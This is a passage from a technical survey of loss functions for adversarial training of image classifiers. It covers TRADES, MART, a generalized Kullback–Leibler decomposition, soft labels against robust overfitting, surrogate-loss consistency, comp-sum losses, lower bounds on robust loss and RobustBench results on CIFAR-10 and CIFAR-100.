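For the attacked cat picture, the first term is 0.95. The strongest wrong class is dog, with a probability of 0.472, so the second term is −log 0.528, or 0.64. With λ = 5, the last term is 5 × 0.16 × 0.335, or 0.27, and the loss is 1.86. If the network had given cat a probability of only 0.245 on the unaltered picture, the factor would be 0.755 instead of 0.335, and the same divergence would count 2.3 times as much.

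Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with MART and 500,000 extra images kept 56.29% accuracy, while the same architecture trained with the same extra images and a TRADES-style penalty kept 59.53%. This comparison does not support MART's weighting, but it does not prove that the weighting is harmful, because the training settings also differed.

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* also uses the factor 1 − p_y(x), but to weight the cross-entropy on unaltered images. Removing the factor lowered clean accuracy slightly.

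### Taking the Kullback–Leibler penalty apart

The TRADES penalty depends on two predictions, and training can reduce it by changing either one. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, separate these effects. Let p be the probabilities and z the logits for the original image, and let q and z′ be those for the attacked image. They prove that the divergence has the same gradients as

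¼ Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼpₖ [(zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ)]² − Σⱼ pⱼ log qⱼ

if the program treats the weights pⱼpₖ, the attacked logits in the first sum and the probabilities pⱼ in the second as constants. The first sum is a weighted squared error between logit gaps, and it changes only the original image's logits. The second is cross-entropy with soft labels, and it changes only the attacked image's logits.

In the cat example, the cat logit is 1 above the dog logit before the attack and 0.2 below it after. The gradient of the second sum with respect to the attacked cat logit is 0.386 − 0.665, or −0.28, so training raises this logit. The gradient of the first sum with respect to the original cat logit is 0.26, so training lowers that one. With β = 6, this gradient becomes 1.53, while the ordinary cross-entropy gradient that raises the original cat logit has a magnitude of only 0.335. This helps explain why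 a larger β lowers clean accuracy.

Cui and colleagues change three things:

- They let the squared error also change the attacked image's logits.
- They raise the weights pⱼpₖ to the power 0.4, which makes them more even. In the cat example, the weight for cat and dog falls from 7.4 times the weight for dog and ship to 2.2 times.
- They compute the weights from average predictions for the whole class, so that one badly misclassified image does not receive misleading weights.

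They tested the changes one after another on CIFAR-100:

| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| The equivalent two-part form | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| Squared error also changes the attacked logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| More even weights, from each image | 64.15% | 31.70% |
| More even weights, from class averages | 65.76% | 31.91% |

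The first two rows have the same gradients in theory, so the differences between them (0.33 points of clean accuracy and 0.09 of robust accuracy) give a rough idea of the noise. The first change made hardly any difference by this standard. Most of the gain in robustness came with the more even weights. Because all the weights are below 1, raising them to the power 0.4 also makes them larger, which strengthens the penalty. In TRADES, however, a stronger penalty lowers clean accuracy, whereas here clean accuracy rose by 2.9 points in total.

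*D2R* (2025) adds a squared error to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network being trained and a second network that guides it, and reports more robustness than with squared error alone. The addition need not be redundant because, by Cui and colleagues' result, the squared-error part of the divergence has no effect on training if the guide is fixed.

### Soft labels and late overfitting

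Rice and colleagues saw robust accuracy decline late in training. This decline is a form of overfitting, and soft labels can reduce it. One-hot targets train the network towards full confidence on every attacked image, including images that the attack has made ambiguous. The network can become fully confident on these images by memorising them.

Suppose a teacher network gives the cat picture the probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), and the student network gives the attacked picture (0.386, 0.472, 0.142). With a one-hot target, the gradient with respect to the student's three logits for the attacked picture is (−0.614, 0.472, 0.142). With the teacher's soft label, it is (−0.279, 0.227, 0.052), which is less than half as large, and it falls to zero once the student matches the teacher. TRADES uses the network's own prediction for the original image as the soft label for the attacked one, so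 the network serves as its own teacher.

*MixACM* uses a robust teacher and the loss

γ² × KL(teacher's probabilities at temperature γ ‖ student's probabilities at temperature γ)

A high γ makes both predictions softer but also shrinks the gradient by roughly γ², and the factor in front compensates for this.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested two remedies together in *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening*. They trained the network partly on soft labels from earlier versions of itself, and they averaged its weights over the later part of training. Across five datasets and several training methods, the combination raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points, but robust accuracy by only 0.22 to 2.03 points. Because the remedies were combined, these gains can't be attributed to the soft labels alone.

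Averaging the weights has since become common even without a teacher. With a typical decay of 0.9975 per update, the average covers roughly the last 400 updates, or about eight passes through CIFAR-10 at 1,024 images per update. Researchers also still study soft labels. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), for instance, weights each training image separately when a student learns from a robust teacher.

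### Why a convex loss can fail under attack

The worst-case error is the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified within the budget. It changes in jumps as the weights change, so training minimises a smoother surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if driving its average worst-case value to the minimum always drives the worst-case error to its minimum too. Cross-entropy is consistent without an attacker. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex surrogate is consistent under attack. This includes two-class cross-entropy, which is convex in the network's score.

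The problem appears even with a single blurry picture that shows a cat half the time and a dog half the time. Suppose the classifier answers cat when its score f is positive. If it always answers cat, its worst-case error is 50%, which is the best possible.

If a classifier's score is 0.01 at some points within the budget and −0.01 at others, the attacker can always reach the wrong answer, so the worst-case error is 100%. But the worst-case cross-entropy is only log(1 + e^0.01), or 0.698, for either label. No classifier can get below log 2, or 0.693, because the average of a convex loss at f and −f is at least its value at 0. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches this minimum while the error stays at 100%. Without an attacker, this classifier would do no worse than any other, since either answer is wrong half the time.

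The example works only because always answering cat and always answering dog are equally good. Frank (2025) proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, under reasonable assumptions about the data, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique in a suitable sense. The failure may therefore be rare for photographs with clear labels.

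Zhang and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee for TRADES. In a two-class version, the two terms of the loss give an upper limit on how far the robust error exceeds the best possible natural error. In the striped example, the best natural error is zero but no classifier has a robust error below 50%, so such a limit cannot show that training has found the best robust classifier.

### Smooth comp-sum losses

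Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, start from a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Let u = Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes. A comp-sum loss with parameter τ is

[(1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1] / (1 − τ)

and becomes log(1 + u), which is cross-entropy, at τ = 1. For the cat picture, u is 0.503. The loss is 0.503 at τ = 0, 0.408 at τ = 1 and 0.335 at τ = 2, where it equals 1 minus the probability of the true class.

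To avoid the failure of convex losses, they first replace the exponential with a margin loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the true class's lead grows from 0 to ρ and is flat elsewhere. In the blurry example with ρ = 1, the classifier with tiny scores of changing sign now has exactly twice the average loss of one that always answers cat with a lead of at least 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the worst-case version of this loss controls the worst-case error:

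excess error ≤ excess loss / C

Here "excess" means the amount above the best value that the chosen family of networks can reach, and C is the comp-sum loss at u = 1, which is 0.69 for τ = 1. The inequality holds for any amount of excess loss, not only in the limit, but in general it includes correction terms that Mao and colleagues say vanish in most common cases. (They multiply by C instead of dividing. That cannot be right, because a two-class network that is wrong on every image has an error of 1 and a loss of only 0.69 at τ = 1.)

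The flat parts of the margin loss make it hard to train with, so Mao and colleagues replace it with a smooth upper bound:

loss = comp-sum loss of z/ρ on the original image + ν × max ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

where g lists the true class's lead over every other class. Like TRADES, this loss has one term for accuracy and one for stability, but it compares logit gaps instead of probabilities. In the cat example, the leads over dog and ship are (1, 2) before the attack and (−0.2, 1) after it. The distance between these lists is 1.56. With τ = 0.4 and ρ = ν = 1, the loss is 0.46 + 1.56, or 2.02.

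The guarantee for the smooth loss is limited because it compares the smooth loss with the lowest value of the margin loss, which the smooth loss may not be able to reach. In the blurry example, the classifier with tiny scores comes arbitrarily close to the smooth loss's own minimum while its worst-case error is 100%. The proof also requires ν to be at least √(K − 1)/ρ for K classes, which is 3 for CIFAR-10 when ρ = 1, but the experiments used ν = 1.

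Those experiments are still among the best controlled in this field. Mao and colleagues used the network designs and training procedure from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, by Gowal and colleagues. The TRADES results in that paper were the best without extra data. Mao and colleagues averaged three runs for each loss and used an attack budget of 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

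| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 84.33% | 55.92% | 55.19% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | Smooth comp-sum | 84.50% | 57.28% | 55.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | TRADES | 85.34% | 57.90% | 57.05% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | Smooth comp-sum | 86.16% | 59.35% | 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | TRADES | 60.56% | 31.39% | 29.93% |
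| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | Smooth comp-sum | 63.10% | 33.76% | 31.05% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34-20 | TRADES | 93.03% | 61.01% | 57.84% |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34-20 | Smooth comp-sum | 93.98% | 62.97% | 58.13% |

The new loss does better in every comparison, and clean accuracy rises too. The gain under AutoAttack is 0.6 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on SVHN. The CIFAR gains are several times the standard deviations, which are at most 0.23 points, but the SVHN gain is not. Under PGD, the gains are about twice as large on the CIFAR sets and nearly seven times as large on SVHN, so testing with a single attack overstates the benefit of a new loss even when the network is trained on attacked images.

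The experiments do not show that the theory explains the gain, because other common values of τ, including the one that gives ordinary cross-entropy, gave similar results. This suggests that the penalty on changes in logit gaps matters more than the choice of τ.

### What is the lowest possible loss under attack?

If an attacker can turn a cat image and a dog image into the same picture, no classifier can label both correctly. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) computes the lowest loss any classifier can achieve under such attacks, for general loss functions. Earlier results of this kind covered only the error rate, or 0–1 loss.

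For a finite set of images, the calculation assigns each image x a number ψ(x), the lowest probability that the classifier gives the true class of x under any attack within the budget. If such attacks can turn several images, each from a different class, into the same picture, their values of ψ sum to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities for that picture sum to 1. Minimising the average of −log ψ(x) under these constraints gives the lower bound for cross-entropy.

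Suppose one cat image overlaps with two dog images in this way. If the cat image gets probability a for its correct class, each dog image gets at most 1 − a for its own. Average cross-entropy is lowest at a = 1/3, where it is 0.64. The average 0–1 loss, extended to probabilities as 1 − ψ, is lowest at a = 0, where it is 0.33. The optimal probabilities differ, but both classifiers label the images in the overlap as dogs.

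The 0–1 bound is also a valid lower bound for cross-entropy, because 1 − p never exceeds −log p, but in this example it is only about half the true minimum. García Trillos and García Trillos cover the losses in between with a parameter α, which is 0 for the 0–1 loss and 1 for cross-entropy. These are Mao and colleagues' comp-sum losses, with α = 2 − τ. The best robust classifier can give some classes a probability of exactly zero only when α is below 1. At 1 or above, the loss would be infinite if such a class turned out to be correct.

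Tests of the method used 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. As expected, the lower bound rose with both the budget and α. Counting only overlaps between two or three classes at a time reduced the computation and hardly changed the bound at small budgets. At large L∞ budgets, the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy, so a value of α slightly below 1 may be a practical substitute.

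Such bounds do not explain why CIFAR-10 classifiers fail at 8/255. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are about 0.21 apart in L∞ distance. Attacks of size 8/255 can turn two images into the same picture only if the images are within 16/255, or 0.063, of each other. The lower bound for these training images is therefore zero with any of the losses above, and the remaining errors come from what networks learn and how well that generalizes to new images.

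### More images and larger networks

We can compare the gain from a new loss with the gain from more data by looking at networks with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 85.34% | 57.05% |
| Smooth comp-sum loss, no extra images | 86.16% | 57.77% |
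| Extra real photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The new loss adds 0.7 points, real photographs add 8.8 and synthetic images add 13.6. The synthetic images came from generators trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The 13.6 figure is from an older RobustBench table that Carlini reproduces. The network with that gain used the TRADES loss from 2019, so the large gain did not require a new loss.

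Network size matters less than data but more than the loss. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, replacing the WideResNet-28-10 with the WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 1.9 points.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a still larger network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million synthetic images. It had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second entry added an operation to a trained network of this kind. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the operation. It ranked second because RobustBench ranks networks by their lowest known robust accuracy and treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

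The pattern on CIFAR-100 is similar. The top entry on RobustBench in April 2026 was a WideResNet-70-16 from 2023, trained with 50 million synthetic images. Its robust accuracy was 42.66%, 12.7 points higher than TRADES reached on the same architecture without extra images, while the smooth comp-sum loss gained 1.1 points. Cui and colleagues report record robustness on RobustBench for their loss, but the top three CIFAR-100 entries that month used other methods. The record probably applies to networks of a particular size or with particular training data.
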